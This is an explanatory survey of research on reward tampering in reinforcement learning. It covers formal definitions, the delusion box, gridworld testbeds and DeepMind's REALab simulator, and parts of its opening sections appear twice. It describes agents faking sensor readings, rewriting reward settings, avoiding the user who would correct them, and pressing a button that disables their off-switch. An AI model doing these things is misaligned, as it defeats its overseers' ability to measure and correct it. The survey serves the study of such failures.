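# Testbeds and Empirical Demonstrations of Reward Tampering

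## What reward tampering is and what an experiment on it needs

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task its designers intended. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. Theorists wrote about the problem for years before anyone studied it in trained neural networks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, was the first such study. Experimenters have looked for tampering in small grid-shaped worlds, in a 3D simulator, and in language models that can edit the code that scores them.

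### Observed reward and true reward

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that selects each action based on what it has seen so far. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Many algorithms discount the return, meaning that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

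The worlds used in these experiments can be tiny. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses boards of at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. On several of these boards, reaching a goal cell adds 50 points and every step subtracts 1, so an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps ends with a return of 40, and a slower agent ends with less.

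Nothing in this loop guarantees that the reward matches what anyone wanted. For example, a parent might pay a child one coin for every tick on a chore chart, where each tick stands for a tidied room. The coins are the observed reward, which the learner actually receives. The tidied rooms are the true reward, which measures what the parent wanted. The two match as long as only the parent holds the pen. Once the child gets the pen, the child can add ticks without tidying, so the coins no longer reliably show how many rooms were tidied.

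The reward process is everything that turns events in the world into the number an artificial agent learns from: sensors, the code of the reward function, often human feedback, and the channel that carries the result. An agent might tamper with any of these parts. The true reward is separate from this process, and the experimenter uses it to judge what the agent does. Some papers call it the intended reward, the hidden reward or the performance function.

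### Changing the rule, changing the evidence, and gaming

The most careful definitions come from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, who worked mostly at DeepMind. Their two models fit into one simplified expression:

observed reward = R( O(s, φ), θ )

Here s is the state of the world, O is what the sensors report about it, and φ is whatever determines how the state is turned into readings. R is the reward function and θ is its current settings. An agent can raise the observed reward by changing θ, changing φ, or finding an s that happens to score well.

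Reward-function tampering is, roughly, changing θ. The exact definition is more complicated because users often want θ to change, for instance when they correct it. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to eventually match the intended one. Typically, the agent must not interfere with the source code or the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers when it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. An agent that avoids the person who would have corrected a faulty reward function has also tampered with it.

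Changing φ is input tampering. The reward function stays the same but receives false information. Some variation in φ is innocent, since a camera's view changes whenever a robot turns its head, so the definition covers only changes beyond the intended range. It also concerns only the facts that matter to the task. For example, a robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera leaves the optics unchanged but breaks the link between the floor and the reading.

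In reward gaming, the agent finds and exploits a state or behaviour that the reward function scores too highly, without changing θ or φ.

Some cases are easy to classify. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, because its designer wants it to explore. It can earn full reward by turning in circles. This is gaming, because the sensors work and the code is intact, but the reward rule was poorly chosen. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical case of input tampering, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The video game Super Mario World has a real bug that lets certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code, so a capable agent could in principle give itself a higher score. Everitt and colleagues classify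 this as reward-function tampering, which for them includes tampering with the function's output. Leike, Krueger and colleagues discuss the same bug in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and concede that such examples are "somewhat contrived".

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the 3D simulator, gives a harder case, in which a hypothetical AI manages an economy and earns reward according to measures such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The AI makes small changes to the survey methods, and reported unemployment falls though nobody has found a job, which looks like input tampering. It also adjusts accounting techniques so that measured GDP rises. Whether an accounting rule is part of the instrument or part of the reward function depends on where one draws the line around the function, and I doubt that economics settles that.

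## What reward tampering is and what an experiment on it needs

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score. Theorists wrote about the problem for years before anyone studied it in trained neural networks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) believed that their paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, was the first to do so. Experimenters have looked for tampering in small grid-shaped worlds, a 3D simulator, and language models that can edit the code that scores them.

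### Observed reward and true reward

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy maps what it has seen so far to its next action. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards so that they count for less. Training adjusts the policy towards higher return. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

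The worlds can be tiny. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses boards of at most 10 by 10 cells, on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. On several boards, reaching a goal cell gives the agent 50 points and each step takes away 1, so an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps ends with a return of 40, and a slower agent ends with less.

Nothing in this loop guarantees that the number reflects what anyone wanted. Suppose a parent pays a child one coin for each tick on a chore chart, where each tick stands for a tidied room. The coins are the observed reward, which the learner receives, and the tidied rooms are the true reward, which measures what the parent wanted. The two match as long as only the parent can mark the chart. A child who can also mark it can earn coins without tidying, so the coins no longer reliably show how many rooms were tidied.

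The reward process turns events in the world into the number an artificial agent learns from. It includes sensors, the code of the reward function, often human feedback, and a channel that carries the result. An agent might tamper with any of these parts. The true reward is the experimenter's own measure and stays outside this process. Some papers call it the intended reward, the hidden reward or the performance function.

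### Changing the rule, changing the evidence, and gaming

The most careful definitions come from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their two models fit into one simplified expression:

observed reward = R( O(s, φ), θ )

Here s is the state of the world, O is what the sensors report about it, and φ is whatever determines how the state is turned into sensor readings. R is the reward function and θ is its current settings. An agent can raise the observed reward by changing θ, by changing φ, or by finding a state s that happens to score well.

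Reward-function tampering roughly means changing θ, but the exact definition has to allow for changes users want, such as their own corrections. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to eventually match the intended one. Typically, the agent must leave alone both the source code and the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers when it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. This includes an agent that avoids the person who would have corrected a faulty reward function.

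Changing φ is input tampering. The reward function stays the same but receives false information. The definition covers only changes beyond the intended range, because some variation in φ is innocent, such as the change in a camera's view when a robot turns its head. It also concerns only the facts that matter to the task. A robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera is tampering with the input even though the optics are unaltered, because the camera's reading no longer depends on the state of the floor.

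In reward gaming, the agent finds a state or behaviour that the reward function scores too highly and sticks to it, without changing θ or φ.

Some cases are easy to classify. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, because its designer wants it to explore. The robot can earn full reward by turning in circles. This is gaming, because the sensors work and the code is intact, but the reward rule is poor. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of input tampering, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The video game Super Mario World has a real bug that lets players run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle write itself a higher score. Everitt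 and colleagues classify this as reward-function tampering, which they define to include tampering with the function's output. Leike, Krueger and colleagues discuss the same bug in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and concede that such examples are "somewhat contrived".

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the 3D simulator, describes a harder, hypothetical case in which an AI manages an economy and earns reward according to indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The AI slightly changes the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls though nobody has found a job, which looks like input tampering. It also adjusts accounting techniques so that measured GDP rises. How to classify this second change depends on whether accounting rules count as part of the instrument or part of the reward function. And since any list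 of indicators leaves something out, an AI that sacrifices whatever is missing is gaming the reward as well.

The definitions don't sharply separate gaming from input tampering. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which false readings fool the reward function. The tomato-watering gridworld, where an agent can make dry plants look watered, is a borderline case. The distinction between gaming and tampering matters mostly for choosing a repair. Leike and colleagues point out that a better reward function cures gaming, at least in principle. It does little against an agent that can bypass or rewrite the function, so the designer then has to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback. Kumar and colleagues explain the distinction through two assumptions that designers usually make without noticing. The first is that feedback is accurate, meaning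 that the reward as sent reflects what the designer wants, and the second is that feedback is secure, meaning that the reward arrives as sent. Gaming exploits a failure of the first assumption, and tampering exploits a failure of the second.

Everitt and colleagues note that a standard Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to identify reward-function tampering. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the user relies on. Without this specification, an agent that flips a switch and collects more reward counts as performing well.

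### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the problem an early formal model. Their agent resembles AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. They placed a delusion box between this agent and the world, which can rewrite any observation before the agent receives it. Each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a program for the box. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step.

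For a reinforcement-learning agent the reward is part of the observation, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can set the box to deliver 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau also worked out how sure the agent has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it pays 1 whenever the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously grants full reward in every world without a box. Using the box therefore wins, at the latest, once

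P > 1 / (2 − r).

The threshold is two thirds when the honest reward is 0.5 and about 0.91 when it is 0.9, so an agent that does well at its task needs to be more confident about the box before it gives up the task.

Ring and Orseau's argument is short because it relies heavily on the assumption that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. A real learner first has to find the box by chance.

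They ran similar arguments for three other designs. An agent that seeks a fixed goal uses the box, and so does one that gets its utility from predicting its inputs correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use it consistently, since an observation it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the world outside. The goal-seeker and the predictor must give up their real observations to use the box, while the reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and keep the rest of its view. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about input tampering. When the agent and the reward function share one set of sensors, false readings deprive the agent of information it needs, which weakens its incentive to tamper. With separate sensors, the agent can falsify the reward function's readings without losing that information.

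Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as the prototypical example of input tampering. This description fits the goal-seeker, whose utility function takes the altered observations as input, better than it fits the reinforcement learner, which overwrites a reward that the environment has already computed.

### The prediction

Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, and another to tamper with the function's inputs. They use "instrumental goal" to mean an event that the agent can bring about and that raises its observed reward. They say "may" because the causal diagrams they use can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. The claim also has at least one exception, since an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

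For an experimenter, the claim is that an agent that maximises observed reward will tamper if it can and if tampering yields more reward than the task.

The second condition can determine whether an agent tampers. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns 1 point every other step, for a return of 50. The board also has a switch that gives 1 point on every step after the agent reaches it. If the switch is 20 steps away, tampering earns 80 points, so the theory predicts that the agent will go for the switch. If it is 60 steps away, tampering earns only 40, so the same agent should work honestly. Honest behaviour on the second board would therefore confirm the theory, but it would give no reason to think the agent would leave a closer switch alone.

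The first condition depends on the agent as well as on the world. Kumar and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at finding tampering behaviours and at recognising that these increase reward. For the same reason, Uesato and colleagues warn that an incentive that doesn't lead today's systems to tamper may lead stronger ones to do so. This prediction is specific enough to test, although critics dispute whether training produces agents that maximise reward at all.

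### What a testbed must contain

A testbed for reward tampering needs a tamper action, meaning an action, a tile or a file edit through which the agent can alter its own reward process. An ordinary simulator lacks one because the reward reaches the agent through a channel outside the simulated world, where no action can affect it. Good behaviour in such a simulator is therefore no evidence about whether the agent would tamper if it could.

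The agent must also be able to discover that it can tamper. In the simulator that Kumar and colleagues built, movable blocks store the reward. When the blocks were too far from the apples that the agent was collecting, the agent never explored enough to learn that tampering was possible, so the researchers had to tune the distance. An agent that doesn't tamper under such conditions may still have a strong incentive to do so. But once researchers have placed the blocks where agents find them, the tampering rate partly reflects that placement and is a poor estimate of how often agents would tamper elsewhere. An agent that learns only from data collected in advance has little or no chance to influence its feedback, even if the means of tampering are within easy reach.

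An experiment on reward tampering needs a real task alongside the tamper action, one that the agent can learn and that earns reward. If the agent has only a tamper action that raises its reward, it will presumably learn to use it. That would show that the learning algorithm works, but not that the agent gave anything up, and it would leave untested the half of the prediction that compares the rewards from tampering and from the task. The task should also be separable from the tampering. Kumar and colleagues point out that when the feedback mechanism consists of things the agent must handle to do its job, it may be very hard to avoid tampering by accident.

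The experimenter also needs a true reward that the agent never sees. Observed reward rises both when an agent masters the task and when it takes over the reward process, so the experimenter can't tell from a rising learning curve which has happened. Leike and colleagues solved this in their gridworlds with the performance function, a second score that measures the agent's behaviour and plays no part in training. They anticipated the objection that judging an agent by a standard it cannot observe is unfair, and replied that such situations are likely to arise in safety-critical uses anyway. A low true reward alone is weak evidence of tampering, since an agent that never learned to navigate will also score badly. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure corruption, the difference between the feedback that was sent and the feedback the agent observes. Corruption without a loss of true reward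 may be harmless, for instance when it affects only feedback that is irrelevant to the task.

Even together, the two measures do not separate accidents from the effects of an incentive. An agent can knock into a block during a random exploratory move, for example, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish "active" tampering from a failure to maintain the feedback mechanism. An experimenter can, however, run a no-tampering baseline, with the same agent on the same task but a reward it cannot alter. When Uesato and colleagues trained such an agent, 6% of its episodes still counted as tampering under their test, although disturbing the blocks could not have earned it any reward. Without this baseline, an experimenter could mistake a 6% tampering rate in an agent that learns from the blocks for evidence of an incentive.

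## Building a gridworld in which the agent can alter its reward

The designer of a gridworld for reward tampering must first decide which part of the reward process the agent can reach. In the simplified expression for observed reward, R( O(s, φ), θ ), the agent could reach φ, which governs the sensor readings, or θ, which sets how the reward function scores them. It could also reach the computed reward before the learning algorithm receives it. Researchers have built worlds of each kind, and one team used the word "wireheading" for a world in which the agent can reach none of these. The choice affects how easily an agent finds the tamper action and whether it can tamper and do its task at the same time.

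### A bucket that hides dry tomatoes

In the tomato-watering world of Leike and colleagues, the agent waters plants by walking onto their tiles. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent is rewarded for the number of plants that look watered, while a hidden performance function counts the plants that really are. When the agent stands on one particular tile, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, whatever its real state. The agent can therefore alter φ but not the reward function.

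Because the plants keep drying out, the agent gets more observed reward by staying in the bucket cell than by watering. Suppose the garden has ten plants, all wet. The chance that at least one dries in the next step is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so an agent that waters diligently has to keep walking and rarely sees all ten wet for long. In the bucket cell, it collects full observed reward at every step. True reward falls because the agent can't water anything from there, and a plant that was wet when it arrived has only a 5% chance of still being wet after 100 steps, the length of a full episode.

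Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns on-policy, so it judges actions by what happens under the policy it is currently following. Rainbow learns off-policy, so it estimates how good an action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. Both used small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes and trained for 1 million steps (at least 10,000 episodes). The researchers trained each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst 25% of runs because A2C was sometimes unstable, which left 15 runs per agent.

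Both agents learned to earn high observed reward but scored badly on the performance function. The researchers wrote that the agents "happily modify their observations instead of watering the tomatoes". The paper reports learning curves and a verbal description but no tampering rate, so it doesn't show how much of an episode a trained agent spends in the bucket.

The dropped runs also limit what the result shows. If Leike and colleagues ranked runs by observed reward, which they don't specify, they may have discarded runs in which the agent never learned to use the bucket. The remaining runs would then show what agents do once they have learned to earn high reward, but not how likely training is to produce an agent that tampers. They also report that both algorithms needed quite a bit of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward. Their graphs mark the best performance any policy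 could reach, but lack a no-tampering baseline showing the same agents in a garden without a bucket.

Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket merely changes its view, when it might be an ingenious device such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that an agent can't work this out from observed reward alone. They write the observed reward in a state s as

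observed reward = C_s( true reward ),

where C_s is whatever corruption applies in that state and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any such world, one can construct a mirror world. The true reward of each state becomes 1 minus its old value, and the corruption changes to compensate, so every observed reward stays the same. An agent that sees only observed rewards behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If it earns 90 points over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other.

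From this, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues derive a bound on regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than an optimal agent that knows which world it is in. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. In the garden, an agent that always refused the bucket would also refuse a real sprinkler. To do well in both cases, it needs information from a source other than its current reward. Leike and colleagues point to methods that let an agent learn the reward of states it isn't in, since having several sources of information about a state's reward makes a false reading easier to detect.

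### A tile that replaces every reward

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis, presented a program that runs approximations of idealised agents in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent is meant to earn reward by finding a dispenser tile, but it can also step on a tile that modifies its sensors. From then on, it receives the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶, in place of every reward.

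The agent is based on AIXI, but it considers only a limited set of possible boards and revises its beliefs about them as it moves. It chooses each action by simulating possible futures six moves ahead. In the run that Aslanides shows, it searches for the dispenser until the tamper tile is within six moves, then goes straight to the tile. After it steps on the tile, every action brings the maximum reward, so it has no reason to do anything useful.

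This was a demonstration of planning, and Aslanides trained no neural network and reported no tampering rates. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, which suggests that its model of the board already included the tile's effect and that, unlike A2C and Rainbow in the tomato garden, it didn't have to discover tampering by chance. The tampered reward was also so large that, if the dispenser gave 100 points at every step, the agent would need 10¹⁴ steps there to match one step of tampering. The agent searched for the dispenser at first only because its planning horizon was short, and one that planned further ahead would presumably have gone for the tile sooner.

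How to classify the tile depends on the definitions used. An online essay, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, reserves the word wireheading for direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, and separates this from changing the reward function or its inputs. The tile fits this definition of wireheading, even though Aslanides describes it as changing the agent's sensors. It also counts as reward-function tampering in the broader sense that includes tampering with the function's output.

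Majha, Sarkar and Zagami reused the program in their work on a taxonomy of wireheading, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also reused it, to build a gridworld with a far smaller temptation. Its goal tiles are worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true value of 0. They ran Q-learning, an off-policy method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The agent got stuck on the corrupt tile, giving up 0.9 points of true reward per step for an extra 0.1 of observed reward. However, the agent did not alter its reward, since the tile's reading was wrong from the start and the agent only had to find it.

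### Rocks, diamonds and a reward with switches

To expose θ, a designer has to put the settings of the reward function on the board. Everitt and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, with a world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and wants rocks kept out of it. At each step the agent receives

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

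The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each setting has its own tile, and the agent flips the setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on that tile. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, returns both settings to their intended values.

The board has one diamond and two rocks. Under the intended settings, the agent earns 1 − 2 = −1 per step when all three are in the goal area. If it flips the rock setting, it earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step for the same three objects. An agent that leaves the settings alone can earn at most 1 per step, by bringing in the diamond and leaving the rocks outside.

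Everitt and colleagues added a complication, which is that the settings are wrong at the start. They reward rocks and penalise diamonds until the agent visits the user. The agent can therefore end up with any of these arrangements:

| Settings (diamond, rock) | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 (at the start) | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
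| +1, −1 (after a visit to the user) | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1 (after tampering) | one diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

From the starting settings, the agent needs only to flip the diamond setting to reach the highest-reward arrangement. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal reward-maximising agent will set both values to +1 and then collect everything. Even if the designer walled off the two switches, the agent would earn 2 per step by avoiding the user's tile and only 1 after being corrected. Avoiding the user is therefore a second way to tamper under their definition.

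Tampering takes more work here because the agent has to push three objects, but the higher reward can make up for a long delay. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and an honest agent gets the diamond into place after 10, for a return of 90. A tampering agent that earned nothing until all three objects were in place would still do better if it finished before step 70.

The optimal tamperer in this world delivers the diamond as asked and brings the rocks too. Unlike an agent in the tomato garden, which has to stop watering to use the bucket, it still does part of its job. An experimenter who checked only whether the diamond had arrived would count the agent as a success.

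Everitt and colleagues derived this result and trained no agents, although they released an implementation of the board with the code for the 2017 gridworlds. They also derived how other kinds of agent would behave on it. One kind evaluates its plans with its current reward function, whatever that function may later become. If such an agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it protects the current one by staying away from both the user and the switches, and it gathers rocks, following the wrong instructions. If it ignores that effect, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended. A third kind treats the user as a source of evidence about the intended reward. Provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. An experimenter could therefore use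 this board to tell several designs apart, which would be difficult with a tile that gives a reward of 10¹⁶.

A variant of the same world exposes φ to tampering. The agent sees only four tiles near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and another adds fake rocks. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. To get the most reward, the agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. Solving the task without tampering takes one step up and one step to the right. Tampering requires repeated visits to a tile, and these bring no reward until the agent looks at the goal area. Here too, Everitt and colleagues worked out the incentive without training an agent.

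A designer can also let the agent influence how it learns its reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) does this on a 4×3 grid, where the agent can ask its father or its mother which career to follow. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching a pile of money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Both give −0.1 for every other move. An agent that can influence the answer has a reason to steer it towards banker, because high scores are easier to get under that function. The experiments compare agents that can influence what they learn with one that can't, and they illustrate faults such as learning the wrong thing and refusing to learn at all.

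### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) approached wireheading through addiction. They started from Redish's 2004 model, in which a brain learns by reducing the error in its predictions of reward. A drug such as cocaine adds a surge to the error signal that even a correct prediction cannot cancel, so the brain keeps raising the value it assigns to situations that lead to the drug.

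Their test world is the video game Snake on a grid of eight cells by eight. The snake begins four cells long, and the game ends when it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed earns 20 points and makes the snake one cell longer. A drug earns k times as much and makes it u cells longer. Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in three settings, repeating the training 20 times in each:

- k = 0 and u = 0, so the drug does nothing
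- k = 1.5 and u = 4
- k = 6 and u = 8

The agents scored highest when the drug did nothing. In the other two settings they settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that this difference wasn't significant. They suggest the agents may have been stuck in a mediocre policy, which better exploration could fix.

The experiment doesn't test reward tampering, because eating the drug doesn't change the reward process. The drug is an item with a drawback, and the agent can learn to predict its reward exactly, so the surge that defines addiction in Redish's model is missing. The study also has no hidden true reward. It defines addictive behaviour as a pursuit of short-term reward that lowers the agent's total reward, which includes the points from drugs. An agent that behaves this way is shortsighted even by the measure it was trained on.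 The lower scores may also have a simpler explanation, because a drug that adds four or eight cells to the snake makes the rest of the game harder.

The settings also don't match the theory they were meant to test. Behzadan and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for addiction, which is that (k − 1)/γ exceeds the number of free cells at the start. They set the discount factor γ to 0.9, and the board has 64 − 4 = 60 free cells. They state that k = 6 satisfies the condition, but 5/0.9 is only about 5.6, and k would have to exceed 55. Their other condition requires u to be larger than k, so a single drug would have to lengthen the snake by at least 56 cells, to 60 of the board's 64. Addiction could still occur without meeting a sufficient condition, but the experiment can't confirm the derivation.

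### Other worlds in the 2017 suite

Several other gridworlds in Leike and colleagues' suite look like tests of reward tampering, but the agent cannot alter the reward process in them. Researchers who reuse the suite, as some have done with language models, can easily misreport a failure in one of these worlds as tampering.

In the boat race, the agent is meant to sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow, so it has no reward incentive to prefer this to sailing laps. Both A2C and Rainbow still learned to do it, perhaps because it was easier to learn. This is reward gaming, because the agent's sensors work and the reward rule stays as written.

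The whisky-and-gold world lets the agent modify itself. Gold is worth 50 points and ends the episode. The agent can first drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but it then moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The whisky changes how the agent chooses its actions, but not how its reward is calculated. Observed and true reward are identical here, so drinking lowers both. Rainbow drank anyway, because its off-policy learning rule values an action as if the agent could follow the best policy afterwards, and the best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. When the researchers switched Rainbow to an on-policy rule, it learned from its random moves to avoid the whisky. Drinking therefore differs from reward tampering, in which the agent succeeds in maximising its reward.

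The off-switch world is a closer case. The agent loses 1 point per step, and its direct route to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it in place for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps. The agent ends with 40 points if it gets through and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −30. If pressing the button adds four steps, the agent ends with 36 every time. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) report in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went directly to the goal. Rainbow did so only because the researchers had changed its code to learn from the move it actually made when the interruption overrode its choice.

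Pressing the button in the off-switch world removes a human's ability to stop the agent but does not change how reward is computed. The interruption only holds the agent still, so blocking it is not reward tampering. It would count as tampering if people used the interruption to correct a faulty reward function, just as avoiding the user does in the rocks-and-diamonds world.

The same suite includes a world with a supervisor who is present in half of the episodes and penalises the agent for taking a shortcut. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, but they had no way to cause the supervisor's absence.

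### When a single step is enough to tamper

In most of these designs the agent can tamper by walking onto one cell. The experiments therefore need little compute and their results are easy to interpret, but tampering is also unusually easy to discover. An agent that moves at random on a small board will soon step on nearly every cell, and if one of them gives more reward than the rest, the agent's learning algorithm will raise the value of going there. If tampering instead required ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time, a random agent would find the sequence about once in a million attempts, or roughly once in a training run as long as those of Leike and colleagues. One success might not be enough to learn from.

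Tampering through the tiles also has almost no drawbacks for the agent. It has to walk to the tile and neglect some work, but nothing blocks its access and it runs no risk of detection. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study in the MiniGrid family of gridworlds, lists this among its limits: the tamper action is always available and, unless stated otherwise, carries no penalty, while real systems may expose their reward channels differently. A designer could vary the difficulty of tampering, for instance by moving the tile further away or making it work only some of the time, and measure where the agent stops using it. This would give a better measure of the strength of the incentive than a single board on which tampering always earns more reward.

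A one-step tile also makes it hard to tell whether the agent represents tampering as anything special. If a designer relabelled the bucket as a sprinkler and changed the performance function to count every plant as watered while the agent stands there, the observations and rewards would stay the same. A2C and Rainbow would therefore learn the same behaviour, but it would now score highly on the performance function. Their results in the tomato garden support the claim that reward maximisers take the highest-reward option they can find, even when that option is tampering, but are not evidence that the agents understood what the bucket did.

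Leike and colleagues warned that simple gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from task complexity, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. They proposed more complex environments as a next step, such as 3D worlds with physics. In such a world, the designer can store the reward in ordinary objects, which an agent might move on purpose or by accident.

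## The REALab simulator, where the reward is stored in movable blocks

REALab is a 3D simulator that DeepMind researchers built to study tampering, and Kumar and colleagues described it in 2020. As in many other simulators, the agent has a first-person view and walks around collecting apples. Unusually, the reward for the apples reaches the agent through blocks in the same world, which the agent can push, carry and throw.

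An ordinary simulator delivers the reward through a channel that the agent cannot affect. Kumar and colleagues thought real systems might not have such a channel. A human supervisor and the computer that runs a reward function are both part of the world that the system acts on. Researchers call an agent in this position embedded. REALab has no protected channel, so its agents must learn from feedback that their own actions can change.

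In REALab, the reward sent can differ from the reward the agent receives, so an agent can maximise the reward it receives while doing badly on the reward sent. The team also hoped to correct a common reaction to reports of tampering, that the agent merely maximised the reward function it was given. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues argue that this reaction typically assumes the wrong framing. It makes sense in an ordinary simulator, where the number the agent receives is the reward by definition.

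### From an action to the observed feedback

The formal model behind REALab is the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p over starting states, a rule f for how actions change the state, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. Here r describes the intended task, so it is the true reward. The model then adds a set K of queries that the agent can send, a set D of possible feedback, and a corruption function c. Each step runs as follows:

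1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k to the feedback provider.
2. The provider computes the feedback d = δ(s, k), where δ is its rule for answering queries.
3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent observes c(s′, k, d), which may differ from d.

The corruption depends on s′, the state after the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback on that same action. If the provider sends a 1 and the agent has just knocked the channel out of place, the agent may read a 12.

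The model allows several kinds of feedback. If the query is always the action the agent takes and δ is r, the provider sends ordinary rewards. If c also returns d unchanged, the model reduces to a standard Markov decision process. The provider can instead send demonstrations, where d is the action an expert would take in state s, or value advice, which scores an action by its long-term consequences as well as its immediate reward. The experimenter judges the agent by the total of r, whichever kind of feedback it learns from.

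A small example from Uesato and colleagues shows why separating the query from the action can matter. The agent's action determines which of two states it enters next. The provider gives 1 for choosing the first state and 0 for choosing the second, but the second state adds 10 to any feedback the agent reads there. An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken reads 1 after choosing the first state and 10 after choosing the second, so it learns to choose the second. If the agent instead picks its query independently of its action, then in the second state it reads 11 when it asks about the first choice and 10 when it asks about the second. In the first state it reads 1 and 0. The first choice scores one point more in both states, as the provider intended. Uesato and colleagues built their proposed remedy, decoupled approval, on this separation.

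The corruption function also takes k as an input, because an agent may be able to raise the feedback for some queries and not others. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuading supervisors is good behaviour. The supervisor would then give better feedback on queries about persuasion, but the same feedback as before on other queries. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and separating the query from the action gives less protection against them.

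If c can be any function at all, no agent can learn reliably. A corruption that replaces every answer with the same constant, for instance, leaves nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore prove their results for a simpler kind of corruption:

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

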